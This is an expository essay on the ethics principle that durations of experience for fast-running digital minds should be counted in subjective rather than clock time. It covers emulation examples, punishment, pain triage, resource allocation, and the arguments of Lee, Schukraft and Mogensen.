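# The principle of subjective rate of time: how to count duration for minds that run fast

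## What the principle says

The principle of subjective rate of time is a proposal in ethics about minds that run faster or slower than a human brain. According to the principle, when the length of an experience affects how good or bad it is, we should count the time the mind lives through rather than the time on the clock. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

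Human brains all work at roughly the same speed, so an hour of toothache on the clock is about an hour of toothache for whoever has it, and people have never needed to choose between clock time and subjective time. A digital mind, one that runs on computer hardware, could run at different speeds. If the same program is moved to a machine that runs it twice as fast, the mind lives through twice as much in every second. There are then two correct answers to how long its headache lasted, one in clock time and one in subjective time.

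All this assumes that a digital mind could have a headache, which would require sentience, the capacity for conscious experiences such as pain. Philosophers dispute whether a computer program could be sentient, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky simply suppose that it could.

### An emulation at a thousand times human speed

Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain subjective time using a hypothetical technology called whole brain emulation, or "uploading". Technicians scan a particular brain in very fine detail, possibly destroying it in the process. They might vitrify it, cut it into thin slices and image the slices with automated microscopes. They combine the resulting map of neurons and connections with a theory of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and run the combined model on a powerful computer. If the procedure works, the program reproduces the essential workings of the original brain. The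 emulation could live in a virtual world or control a robot body in the physical one.

The example is well chosen because the emulation is the same program on a fast machine as on a slow one. It can go through the same steps in the same order on both, so nobody has to compare two different kinds of mind.

Now suppose the emulation runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches the physical world through a video camera. Somebody drops a coffee mug. The emulation sees it sink slowly towards the floor, and meanwhile finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails. One second on the clock is 1,000 subjective seconds, or about 17 minutes, so a mug's fall from a table, which takes about 0.4 seconds, lasts between six and seven minutes for the emulation. Bostrom used the image again in his book *Superintelligence*, this time with a teacup and a mind running 10,000 times faster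 than a brain, and *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces the passage.

The conversion is a multiplication:

subjective duration = s × clock duration

Here s is the speed-up factor, a mind's speed divided by that of the human brain it is compared with. An emulation at human speed has s = 1, and a slower one has s below 1. If somebody pauses the program, s is 0 and no subjective time passes. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think s = 1,000,000 should be physically possible, partly because the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only 150 metres per second, about half a millionth of the speed of light. With s = 1,000,000, a subjective year takes 31 seconds and a subjective millennium takes eight and a half hours.

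The mug looks slow only because the emulation runs faster than the world it is watching. If the same emulation were in a virtual world that also ran a thousand times faster, virtual mugs would appear to fall at the ordinary pace, but it would still live through about 17 minutes in each second on an outside clock. Andreas Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher and the principle's most thorough critic, similarly observes in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) that a fast emulation that perceives the world as it normally does would presumably find time passing neither quickly nor slowly.

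One objection to counting duration in clock time comes from special relativity. Observers in relative motion disagree about how much time separates two events, so a total measured in "objective" time seems to depend on who is measuring. A reader raised this objection early in *Sentience and clock speed*, the forum thread that Tomasik (2011) opened about a draft of the chapter. Mogensen answers it by taking the duration of a pain to be its proper time, the time an ideal clock would show if it travelled with the sufferer. All observers agree on that number, so relativity does not by itself favour subjective time.

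### The wording

Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that when an experience's length is "of basic normative significance", "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts." The principle applies only in cases where length has this basic significance.

The word "basic" restricts the principle to cases where duration matters in itself. An hour-long headache is worse than a five-minute one because it involves more pain. The headache may also make someone miss a train, but the principle doesn't cover that loss, which depends on clock time. Similarly, a fast emulation that has promised a human colleague an answer by noon has a deadline in clock time. The restriction also makes the principle conditional and fairly easy to accept. Someone who thought that only the worst moment of a pain matters, and never its length, could accept the principle without ever having to apply it.

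The principle also covers only experiences, but other things that have a duration, such as desires, may matter morally too. On some theories, a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want, and Mogensen cites the philosopher Dale Dorsey for the view that longer-held desires carry more weight because they affect a person's welfare at more times. If an emulation with s = 1,000 has wanted something for an hour by the clock, the principle as worded leaves open whether it has wanted it for an hour or for six weeks.

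Bostrom had already written about time and desire in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* (2006), published in the journal *Analysis and Metaphysics*. His home page listed the work in 2003, with the remark that it would need serious revising. The page described it as a discussion of whether satisfying a desire matters more if someone has held it longer, and whether past desires count. A later page, *Some additional old, moldy items*, lists it among his abandoned drafts.

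The principle determines only which duration to count, not how much duration matters. One can accept it and still think that the second hour of a pain adds less badness than the first, or that intensity matters far more than length. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe subjective time as the "more fundamental" notion, which still allows clock time to matter in derivative ways.

They "formulate (but do not argue for)" the principle, as an example of the kind of ethical claim that fast minds might call for. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft bioethics thesis on the same side of the question, criticizes them for effectively just stating the answer. That description is fair, although they were open about it.

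### Two totals for one pain

To see what hangs on the choice, let i(t) be the intensity of a pain at clock time t, and suppose that its badness adds up from moment to moment in proportion to its intensity. (This is an extra assumption. The principle does not require it, but it makes the comparison easy to write down.) Going by the clock, the total is

∫ i(t) dt

and going by subjective time it is

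∫ s(t) i(t) dt

For a mind that runs at human speed, s is always 1 and the totals are equal. Writing s as a function of t allows for a mind whose speed changes.

Suppose a woman has a headache of intensity 5 for one hour, and an emulation has a headache of intensity 5 for ten seconds of clock time. The emulation runs at s = 1,000 for the first four seconds and at s = 100 for the other six. If we multiply intensity by clock time, the woman's total is 5 × 3,600 = 18,000 and the emulation's is 5 × 10 = 50, so her headache is 360 times as bad. If we use subjective time instead, her total is still 18,000, but the emulation has lived through 4 × 1,000 + 6 × 100 = 4,600 seconds, about 77 minutes. Its total is 5 × 4,600 = 23,000, so its headache is worse than hers. A doctor who could prevent only one headache, and chose the worse one, would prevent the woman's if measuring by clock time and the emulation's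 if measuring by subjective time.

In both formulas, the intensity i(t) must not already include the speed. Someone who gave the emulation's pain a higher score because more of it fits into each second, and then multiplied by s, would count the speed twice. A defender of clock time who let i(t) rise a thousandfold along with the speed would get the same total as the subjective formula. The two sides really disagree only if both use i(t) to mean how much the pain hurts at a given moment, which is why Mogensen compares pains of equal intensity.

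If τ is subjective time, then dτ = s(t) dt and the subjective total becomes ∫ i dτ. The speed s no longer appears, so the total depends on how the pain unfolds over the course of the program, whatever the speed of the machine. Two comparisons are easy to confuse here. If one whole headache runs from start to finish on a machine twice as fast, the subjective total stays the same and the clock total halves. If a steady headache instead lasts one minute by the clock on each machine, the subjective total is twice as large on the faster one and the clock total is the same.

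### Fast minds and distorted time

Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish a change in the rate of subjective time from the everyday feeling that an hour passed in five minutes or that a dull lecture went on for ever. They give two examples to show the difference.

One is a mistake about how much time has passed. A man who thinks it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two has lost track of 75 minutes, but he lived through all of them. In Mogensen's moral version, someone has a pain for six minutes but believes before, during and ever after that it lasted no more than five. She is no better off for believing it. Judged duration, how long a subject thinks an experience lasted, can be wrong, and correcting it does not change how much pain there was.

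Stimulant drugs are a harder case because thoughts really do speed up, and more time seems to have passed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky reply that even in a "cocaine-addled brain" the basic neurological computations probably run at about their usual speed. More likely, the brain jumps faster from one thought to the next and spends less subjective time on each. If a sober person has 20 thoughts in a minute at three seconds each, and a drugged person has 60 at one second each, both have experienced a minute.

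Bostrom and Yudkowsky tie subjective time to the speed of the underlying processing, not to the number of thoughts. Their claim about cocaine is a hedged guess about neuroscience, for which they cite no evidence, but the distinction doesn't depend on it. If some drug did make every process in the brain run 5 per cent faster, their account would imply that its user lives through 5 per cent more time. Emulations give a clearer contrast. An emulation running at s = 1 on a simulated dose of stimulant has racing thoughts but gains no time. If it runs undrugged at s = 1,000, it gains a great deal of time, though its thoughts seem to it to go at their normal pace.

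Bostrom and Yudkowsky introduce subjective time through an example but never define it. The example is enough for an emulation, because the original brain does the same processing and we can divide the emulation's speed by the brain's. A digital mind that wasn't copied from a brain has no original to compare it with, so it is unclear what its s would be. It is also unclear whether the rate of processing should matter, or something in the experience itself, which Mogensen calls felt duration.

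### Why equal moral status does not settle it

A simpler idea that might answer the question is that digital minds deserve the same treatment as human ones. Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend that idea earlier in the chapter, in terms of moral status. A being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, which rules out doing certain things to it. Their principle of substrate non-discrimination is that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one is made of silicon and the other of living tissue. They argue that denying this would be similar to racism. Their principle of ontogeny non-discrimination extends the point to beings that differ only in how they came to exist, much as most people already think that a cloned child would have the same status as any other child. Bostrom had held both views for some time. In *Ethical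 Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001), he compared "carbon-chauvinism" with racism, and in the abstract of a later printing he also denied that a being's origin affects its status.

If one accepts the two principles, many questions about artificial minds become familiar ones, because an artificial mind should be treated as one ought to treat a human mind of the same quality in a similar situation. Speed makes it hard to decide which situations are similar. Suppose an emulation has the same moral status as a human, so that like pains get like weight. Ten seconds of clock time in pain at s = 1,000 could then count as ten seconds of human pain or as nearly three hours of it. Someone who believes in equality can defend either answer, and each side can accuse the other of bias, since clock time counts nearly three hours of a fast mind's suffering as ten seconds, while subjective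 time gives that mind a thousand times a human's claim on every second of a doctor's attention.

Ordinary moral rules do not help much, because people developed them for beings whose subjective and objective durations agree. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say this is why there is no ready answer to questions about how long an emulation's prison sentence should be, or whose pain to relieve first. They regard a variable rate of subjective time as an exotic property of artificial minds, without clear parallels in the present world. Animals may be a parallel, however. In *The Subjective Experience of Time* (2020), Jason Schukraft of the research organisation Rethink Priorities put the chance that animal species differ in their experience of time in morally relevant ways at about 70 per cent. If they do, the choice between subjective and objective totals already arises for animals.

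## What follows for punishment, pain relief and the sharing of resources

Laws and welfare rules often specify periods in years or months. For a fast mind, a calendar year differs in length from a year of experience, so anyone who accepts the principle has to work out which one each rule is about.

### Prison sentences

Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a court that sentences an emulation to four years in prison. At s = 1,000, the emulation would experience 4,000 subjective years in four years of clock time, whereas four subjective years would take 35 hours.

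If the court wants the sentence to be as hard on the emulation as four years would be on a human, it should order the 35 hours, because the principle measures boredom and confinement by the prisoner's subjective time. But courts also imprison people to protect the public, and how long that protection lasts depends on the speed of whoever needs protecting. For humans, that means clock time, so a 35-hour sentence protects them from a dangerous emulation for only 35 hours. If its likely victims are other emulations running at s = 1,000, the same sentence gives them four years of safety.

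Deterrence and reform depend partly on subjective time and partly on objective time. An emulation tempted by crime has as much reason as a human to dread four subjective years in prison. But its human friends and employer would hardly notice its absence, whereas a human released after four years may have lost both. Reform takes subjective time, to learn a trade or get over an addiction, but a human therapist could not help much because a one-hour session would last about six weeks for the patient.

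A court that controls the hardware could choose separately how long the prisoner experiences the sentence and how long the public is protected. To make a prisoner live through four years while the public gets ten years of protection, it would run the emulation at s = 0.4. Pausing the program would protect the public indefinitely and add nothing to the prisoner's suffering. However, slowing someone down can also cut them off from their friends, a real harm that the principle does not measure. If an emulation spends four years at s = 1 while its friends all run at s = 1,000, they will have lived 4,000 years without it by the time it is released. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg has raised the related question of whether a human emulation has a right to live in real time, so that it can take part in non-digital society. The economist Robin Hanson criticizes the proposal in *Random Rights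 Are Bad*.

Sped-up prison sentences became a public controversy in 2014 because of *Enhanced punishment*, a 2013 blog post by the philosopher Rebecca Roache. She was responding to the case of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old whose mother and stepfather had starved, tortured and killed him. Roache called their life sentences, with a minimum of thirty years, "almost laughably inadequate" and asked how technology might make such sentences more severe. One idea was to upload the criminal and run the upload at s = 1,000,000, so that it served 1,000 years in eight and a half hours. She wrote that this would be much cheaper for the taxpayer than extending criminals' lifespans to serve 1,000 years in real time. A few more hours would allow several subjective centuries of rehabilitation. Roache doubted that this would ever be practicable, because it might never be clear whether uploading moves a person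 onto a computer, copies them or kills them.

After newspapers reported the idea as a plan, Roache replied in *The future of punishment* (2014) that she endorsed none of these punishments and was using them to ask what punishment is for. She argued that people who punish only for results can find out which methods work, so the special puzzle is for retributivists, who think offenders deserve a penalty in proportion to the crime. Rules against inhumane treatment stop the state from punishing the worst crimes in proportion, and a very long subjective sentence might look like a way round those rules.

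Luke Davies, in *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment* (2014), argued that a thousand years of simulated hard labour would be torture, because it would do serious psychological damage even if it did no physical harm. He considered thirty years without liberty a severe penalty already, but admitted that he had no principle for telling severe punishment from torture. He also worried that a drug that sped up a prisoner's mental processes would leave the prisoner shut in with his own thoughts, because events outside would not speed up too. A fast emulation that could only watch the ordinary world would have the same problem, though one in an equally fast virtual world would not. Sandberg, who was writing a paper on the subject with Roache, commented under Davies's post that he found rehabilitation and keeping offenders away from the public more plausible reasons for punishment, and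 that extra suffering helps with neither.

Everyone in this dispute assumes that the prisoner would experience a thousand years. By the clock, the sentence lasts one working day, which is too short to be either torture or a fitting penalty for murder. The principle cannot settle how much punishment anyone deserves, but it does rule out defending the sentence as mild on the grounds that it lasts only a day.

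The principle also treats the sped-up upload differently from another of Roache's examples, a hypothetical pill that would make a prisoner feel as if he were serving a thousand years. She described it in an interview with the magazine *Aeon*, which Gizmodo excerpted. The pill adds no subjective time, so the principle gives no reason to count the sentence as longer, though the drug might still be cruel for other reasons.

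A longer sentence isn't always worse for the prisoner. Roache points out that many American prisoners on death row appeal to have their sentences changed to life imprisonment, which suggests that they would rather live in prison than die. An emulation that serves 4,000 subjective years also gets 4,000 subjective years of life, which benefits it if those years are worth living.

### Whose pain to relieve first

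Bostrom and Yudkowsky also ask whether a fast AI's pain is more urgent than a human's, because the AI suffers for longer during each second of delay. If we again assume that the badness of a pain adds up in proportion to its intensity, a pain of intensity i adds s × i to the total for every second on the clock.

Suppose a human and an emulation at s = 1,000 both have a pain of intensity 5 that will continue until someone treats it. One doctor can treat either of them in ten minutes. Whoever is treated second waits an extra ten minutes of clock time, which the human experiences as ten minutes and the emulation as nearly a week. The doctor should therefore treat the emulation first, and should treat the human first only if her pain were more than a thousand times as intense. With a smaller speed-up, a difference in intensity can more easily outweigh the difference in speed. If the emulation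 runs at s = 10 with a pain of intensity 1, and the human's pain has intensity 20, the human should go first.

The length of the treatment matters too. Suppose a human and an emulation running at s = 1,000 are in equally intense pain, and the human needs a ten-second injection while the emulation needs a day of repairs. Treating the human first makes the emulation wait just under three subjective hours, whereas treating the emulation first makes the human wait a whole day, so the human should go first.

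The pains in these cases last until help comes, but some pains run a fixed course. If each patient has a headache that will take one subjective hour to pass, the emulation's is over in 3.6 seconds. The two headaches are equally bad, so a doctor who could prevent only one would have no reason to prefer either patient. Once both headaches have started, the doctor can usually help only the human.

If pausing the emulation is safe and it does not object, a technician could pause it while the doctor treats the human. No subjective time would pass for the emulation, so the conflict would disappear. Even if the conflict remains, the principle does not require the doctor to add up pain across patients. Someone who thinks each patient deserves an equal chance of being treated first could accept the principle and toss a coin.

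The same arithmetic affects any rule about how digital minds should fare over time. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) recommends that such minds spend an overwhelming portion of their subjective time above the point where experience turns from bad to good. Suppose an emulation spends one minute of each hour miserable at s = 1,000 and the other 59 minutes contented at s = 1. Measured by an ordinary clock, it is contented 98 per cent of the time, but in subjective time it is miserable for 1,000 of every 1,059 minutes, or 94 per cent.

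### Buying subjective time

Bostrom had already worked with Carl Shulman, a colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on what digital minds could claim from the rest of society. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) calls a being a super-beneficiary if it turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. Speed is one of nine ways the paper lists that digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, along with others such as being cheap to house or feeling more intense pleasure.

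Computer chips run at gigahertz rates, millions of times faster than neurons fire, and signals can travel faster in hardware than in nerves. From this, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that humanlike digital minds could probably think thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions, "given a sufficient supply of hardware". The supply matters because simulating even one neuron for an instant takes many operations, and a brain has billions of neurons working at once, so the speed-up can't be calculated from a chip's clock rate alone.

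"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" argues that if a mind experiences thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, subjective time seems the right measure of how much well-being it gains from a longer life. The paper cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who stated this principle without arguing for it. If Mogensen is right to doubt that fast minds deserve the extra weight, this step fails, though the paper's other eight routes to digital minds that gain more well-being than humans from the same resources may remain open.

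A faster mind costs more because it needs more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate, in *The Age of Em* (2016), that doubling the speed would take close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well above the human one. Near the limits of the technology, each further increase would cost more. In *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, the research group AI Impacts explains that, in Hanson's reasoning, computing costs rise with speed but memory costs stay about the same, because a fast mind has no more to store at any moment than a slow one.

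As an example with invented prices, suppose an emulation's memory costs $100 per calendar year and computing costs another $100 for each unit of speed.

| Speed (s) | Cost of one calendar year | Cost of one subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $110 | $1,100 |
| 1 | $200 | $200 |
| 10 | $1,100 | $110 |
| 1,000 | $100,100 | $100.10 |

An emulation with $100,100 to spend can live a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. A human with the same money can live more comfortably, and perhaps a little longer, but cannot buy anything close to a thousand years. This is why Shulman and Bostrom say that digital minds could get more subjective life-years per dollar than humans usually can. Someone who counted clock time would use the middle column instead and conclude that speed is a waste of money, since $100,100 runs one emulation for a year at s = 1,000 but could run 910 for a year at s =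 0.1.

In the table, the price of a subjective year never falls below $100, however fast the mind runs. Speed lets one individual keep buying life at a steady price, but it does not make that price low. If computing cost ten million dollars per subjective year, a fast emulation would be a very poor use of money. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper than supporting a human brain and body. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post written for Arb Research, objects that they offer little evidence for this beyond the general fall in computing costs. The objection also applies to the case for giving money to fast minds, which depends on the price.

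### One fast mind or a thousand slow ones

The same processors could run one mind at s = 1,000 or a thousand minds at s = 1. Over a calendar year, each option produces a thousand subjective years, so the two are equal in duration under the principle. Measured by the clock, the fast mind has one year of experience and the slow minds have a thousand years between them.

Bostrom and Shulman's later, tentative propositions support the equality. They hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one, other things being equal, and that running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience. By these propositions, if a program contains one subjective year, a thousand machines that each run it once at human speed produce the same amount of experience as one machine that runs it a thousand times in a row at s = 1,000.

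Two options can differ in value even when they contain the same total duration. One person who lives for a thousand years can finish long projects and keep old friends, but may also get tired of life. A thousand people who live for a year each form a thousand separate sets of memories, and if the program then stops, all thousand die. The fast mind also needs slightly less hardware, because it needs only one store of memory.

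The options also differ in who benefits. Copying a mind seems to create new individuals, whereas speeding one up gives more life to somebody who already exists. This matters for person-affecting views, on which morality is about improving people's lives rather than creating people with good lives. Someone who holds a strict version sees no reason to create the thousand minds, however good their lives would be, but can't dismiss an existing emulation's request for a faster machine on the same grounds. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think speed is especially relevant to such views. They add that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the original running twice. If it is the original, copying might also benefit an existing individual.

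Anyone now alive could in principle become a super-beneficiary too, if Bostrom and Shulman are right. They think that uploading could count as survival, and they list a vast increase in mental speed among the things uploaded humans could gain.

### Who should get the resources

Minds of this kind may be a distant prospect. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of 67 people with relevant expertise, a group that probably over-represents those who take the topic seriously. One question asked what share of digital minds' total welfare, ten years after the first such mind, would come from individuals with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. Participants were told to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answer was 7.5 per cent, the mean was 23.1 per cent and the most common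 answer was zero. Some participants named faster experience as a route to such a capacity. Others doubted that anyone would have a commercial reason to build these minds, or that welfare grows in step with computing power. One point raised in answer to a related question was that speed would add no welfare if welfare depends on objective duration. Because the low median reflects all these doubts together, it does not show whether participants accept the principle.

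If super-beneficiaries existed, Shulman and Bostrom write, a simple utilitarian would want humanity to give them all its resources and perish, unless it were still useful to them. Many people would reply that nobody has a duty to give away all they own, and that taking other people's property is wrong. Shulman and Bostrom accept that many moral theories support this reply, but they argue that ordinary commitments also create problems. Suppose a state pays everyone a basic income, to which humans and digital minds have an equal claim. If the state divides the money so as to do the most good, it will pay for a year of a digital mind's life before it pays for a day of a human's.

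The Arb Research post objects that fair treatment does not require equal payments or payments in proportion to benefit. Many states pay more to disabled people because they need more, and could pay more to humans for the same reason. This is a good answer where survival is at stake, especially against claims based on speed, because an emulation that can live at s = 1 does not need a thousand times the money to survive, even if it could make excellent use of it. But need does not settle how to divide what is left once everyone has enough, and a fast mind can still argue for a larger share of that because it would gain more.

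The same post argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse the claim that digital minds will be numerous with the claim that each will be unusually efficient. If digital minds are numerous, it follows only that they may have most of the world's well-being in total. The criticism is fair where Shulman and Bostrom discuss copying, but it does not apply to speed, because speed increases what each individual can gain.

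Others might say that humans may favour their own kind, as states favour their own citizens. Shulman and Bostrom answer that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other human groups, and that digital minds who work alongside humans may be closer to them socially than strangers on another continent. They do not rule out privileges for humans, and propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing under this split, and humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as having everything, because an economy of digital minds would be so rich.

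The Arb Research post notes that Shulman and Bostrom never explain the 90 per cent. Presumably they assume that extra wealth benefits the very rich less and less. That is plausible for humans who stay biological, but it fits badly with what they say about speed. A human who uploads could buy subjective years at a nearly constant price, and would lose a great deal by getting a ten-thousandth of the total, unless that share were already enough to reach the fastest speed the technology allows.

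The compromise would also have to last. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and revolutions keep happening at their historical intervals, measured in the subjective time of digital minds, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. In a society of minds running at s = 1,000, an arrangement that protects one human for 80 years has to hold for 80,000 subjective years.

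## The case for the principle: one mind run at different speeds

Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave no argument for the principle, but other writers have tried to supply one, mostly by comparing pains that are equally intense at every moment and differ only in how fast the sufferer's mind runs.

### An hour of pain at double speed

In *Subjective Duration* (2013), the philosopher Geoffrey Lee begins with an easy choice between one hour and two hours of constant pain at the same intensity. One hour is better, mainly because it involves less pain. The obvious way to measure the amount of pain is to add up its intensity over clock time, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues did in 1997.

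Lee then changes the example so that both sessions last one hour by the clock and hurt equally at every moment, but all the processing in the patient's brain runs twice as fast during one of them. The patient knows that the faster session will be just like two ordinary hours of the same pain. Lee thinks common sense favors the other session, and most people would probably choose it. If so, they are not judging by clock time, which is the same for both. Lee adds that we have reason to prefer a subjectively shorter pain even if it is longer by the clock, although a pain that takes up the whole day is also more inconvenient.

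The example is persuasive partly because of how Lee describes it. Telling a patient that the hour will be just like two hours more or less tells them that it contains twice as much pain. The choice is less obvious if the doctor says instead that the patient's neurons will fire twice as fast, that the pain will never hurt more than it otherwise would, and that it will end at three o'clock either way.

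A patient with a sped-up brain in an ordinary room could also have twice as many anxious thoughts about the next minute, and the clock on the wall would seem slow. Someone could want to avoid these effects without believing that the pain itself lasts longer. Defenders of subjective time can respond by imagining that the patient's surroundings speed up too, as in the simulation argument, so that nothing seems slow.

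Lee denies that experiences have any intrinsic felt length and concludes that preferences like this one may need revising. He does not use the example to prove the principle.

### Felt intensity and felt length

In *The Subjective Experience of Time*, Schukraft argues from an analogy with intensity. If the same electric shock hurts one animal more than another, the first animal is worse off, because what matters is how much the shock hurts rather than how strong it is. Schukraft takes the badness of a pain to be its intensity multiplied by its duration, and sees no reason to measure duration with a clock when intensity is measured from the animal's point of view.

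Mogensen replies in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a forum summary of his paper, that Schukraft draws the wrong parallel. When someone touches a hot stove, the temperature of the stove is distinct from the intensity of the burning sensation. Similarly, the time the hand spends on the stove is distinct from how long the sensation lasts. We should care about the sensation in both cases, but we can still measure how long it lasts with a clock.

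Suppose an emulation running at s = 1,000 touches a virtual stove and gets a burn that hurts for two subjective hours, or 7.2 seconds of clock time. By Schukraft's analogy, we should ignore how long the hand was on the stove, but that leaves open whether to count the pain as 7.2 seconds or two hours.

Mogensen thinks the real counterpart of counting subjective time would be caring about how intense a sensation seems rather than how intense it is, and he is not sure that this makes sense. Schukraft could answer that felt duration is part of the pain, not an opinion about it. His report does separate the two, arguing that a stubbed toe hurts a woman with short-term memory loss just as much even though she will form no memory of it. But this answer assumes that a pain has a felt length distinct from its clock length, which the analogy was supposed to help establish.

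Mogensen therefore sees a 10 to 30 per cent chance that animal species experience time differently in morally relevant ways, though he calls his view unstable. Schukraft puts the chance at 70 per cent. Mogensen is no more doubtful than Schukraft that the differences exist, but he doubts that they matter morally.

### Simone's recorded life

Many people find a thought experiment about simulation more convincing than either of these arguments. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes spread through the nervous system of a woman called Simone at birth and record all her neural activity, down to the molecules, until she dies. Engineers then use the recording to simulate her whole neural life on a computer. If consciousness does not depend on what a mind is made of, each simulation creates a new person with exactly Simone's experiences.

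The engineers run the simulation several times on hardware set to different speeds, so some runs take less than an hour and others take decades. If Simone lived for 80 years, a one-hour run has a speed-up factor of about 700,000. Every copy has the same thoughts in the same order, including thoughts about time. On her thirtieth birthday, each copy believes she has lived for thirty years, and nothing around her ever seems unusually slow.

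Mogensen's argument has two premises. The first is that the runs are equally good or bad for the people in them, as far as this depends on how their lives feel. The second is that the best explanation of this equality is that subjective time is the right measure of pleasures and pains, since the runs have the same felt duration despite enormously different clock times.

Mogensen is willing to accept the explanation if the runs are equal, but he denies that we have good reason to think they are. In the introduction to the 2023 version of the paper, he also gave some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration matters fundamentally, and that longer pains are worse for some reason not essentially related to time. If that is right, the runs could be equal without the principle explaining why.

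Counting clock time has an odd consequence. Suppose Simone spent one year of her life in severe pain. That year takes 45 seconds at s = 700,000 and two years at s = 0.5. By the clock, the copy on the slow machine suffers 1.4 million times as much as the copy on the fast one, although they think, say and do exactly the same things. On this view, an operator could relieve nearly all of the suffering by moving the program to a faster machine, without changing any event in Simone's life. If her life was happy overall, the operator ought to slow it down.

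*The Subject in Subjective Time* makes the same cost vivid with an arcade game from the television series *Rick and Morty*, in which the player lives through a whole human life in a few minutes. The thesis compares three versions of the game:

- In one, the player's brain runs so fast that the player really does live through decades.
- In another, the player spends a few minutes on an ordinary game.
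- In a third, the player also spends only a few minutes, but starts with false memories of having lived for decades.

If average happiness is the same, the fast game and the ordinary one contain equal well-being by the clock. The fast game and the one with false memories are also alike at the moment the player wakes up. Yet the fast game seems to matter far more to the player's life than either of the others. The thesis says this is easier to feel than to explain. It also rejects trading one second of agony for half a second in which the same agony lasts a million subjective years, even though the trade would halve the agony as measured by the clock.

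### Matching the moments

One reason to think that Simone's runs are equal is that she could not tell them apart. Vacchablogga's blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) argues for subjective time from the principle that two experiences have the same intrinsic value if what it is like to have them is exactly the same. A pain that lasts five minutes by the clock feels the same as a ten-minute pain during which time seems to pass twice as quickly, so by this principle they are equally bad.

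The post also suggests that the ten-minute pain may still seem worse because we can describe it as ten one-minute pains and the other as only five. But more pain is worse than less only if everything else is equal, and here time seems to pass at a different rate in each case.

Mogensen asks what it means for two experiences to be indistinguishable when each lasts for some time. A woman in her sixth minute of pain may feel just like a woman in her first minute who falsely remembers five earlier ones. Their experiences are alike only at that point, and the woman who has been in pain for six minutes is worse off. A test of indistinguishability therefore has to compare the experiences from beginning to end, which requires knowing which moment of one corresponds to which moment of the other.

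If we match moments by the clock, Simone's runs are easy to tell apart. Half an hour after the start, the copy in the one-hour run is 40 years old, while a copy running at human speed is still a newborn. If we match them by subjective time, the runs are indistinguishable, but this assumes that subjective time is the right measure. Mogensen therefore tries a neutral test. Two experiences count as indistinguishable if all their moments can be paired one to one so that the subject cannot tell the paired moments apart.

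Simone's runs pass this test, but so do two pains that are clearly not equally bad. Imagine a mind that exists for one second, in constant pain throughout, with only enough memory to connect each instant with the few milliseconds around it. Now imagine that the same mind exists for two seconds in the same constant pain. We can label the moments of the shorter pain with the numbers from 0 to 1 and those of the longer one with the numbers from 0 to 2, and pair them by the rule

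f(t) = 2t

The moment at 0.25 seconds in the shorter pain goes with the one at 0.5 seconds in the longer one, the moment at 0.5 goes with the one at 1, and so on. Every moment in each pain has exactly one partner in the other, and the two feel the same. The pains are therefore indistinguishable by the neutral test, yet the two-second pain is surely worse. So pains that are indistinguishable in this sense need not be equally bad.

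Lee had used the same kind of pairing to reach a different conclusion. He matched each moment of a five-minute pain with the moment three times as far into a fifteen-minute pain. Since he thinks clock duration makes no difference to how an experience feels, he inferred that the two pains have no intrinsic experiential difference. Lee calls this result paradoxical but accepts it, whereas Mogensen denies that passing the test makes two pains equally bad.

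A reader of *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* objected that Mogensen's test was implausible from the start, because the numbers from 0 to 1 also pair off one to one with the numbers from 0 to 2, and nobody concludes that the two ranges are the same. Mogensen answered that his test also requires the subject to be unable to tell the paired moments apart. It does, but this condition doesn't help with length. A pairing between two continuous intervals can stretch or squeeze them by any amount, so it carries no information about how much of anything they contain.

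The counterexample also leaves open how fast the mind runs in the longer case. If its speed is unchanged, it lives through two subjective seconds, and people who count subjective time will agree that it is worse off. If it runs at half speed, they will say that the two pains are equally bad, and that is much less obviously wrong. The counterexample shows that pains can pass the neutral test without being equally bad, but it does not refute the principle.

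A stricter test for digital minds pairs off computational steps. Two runs of Simone's program at different speeds go through the same finite number of steps, so each step in one run has exactly one partner in the other. At an unchanged speed, two seconds of constant pain take twice as many steps as one second, so their steps cannot be paired in this way. Defenders of subjective time want both results. However, Simone cannot observe the steps of her own processing, so the test depends on the idea that the same computation always produces the same amount of experience, and no longer on what she can tell from the inside.

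### A computation has no clock

That idea is the other reason to think Simone's runs are equal. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols one at a time according to a table of rules. Its computation is the series of states it goes through. The model doesn't represent how long the machine stays in each state, so going through the same series in an hour or in decades is the same computation. If a mind is essentially a computation of this kind, how long the computation takes should make no difference to the mind or to how well its life goes.

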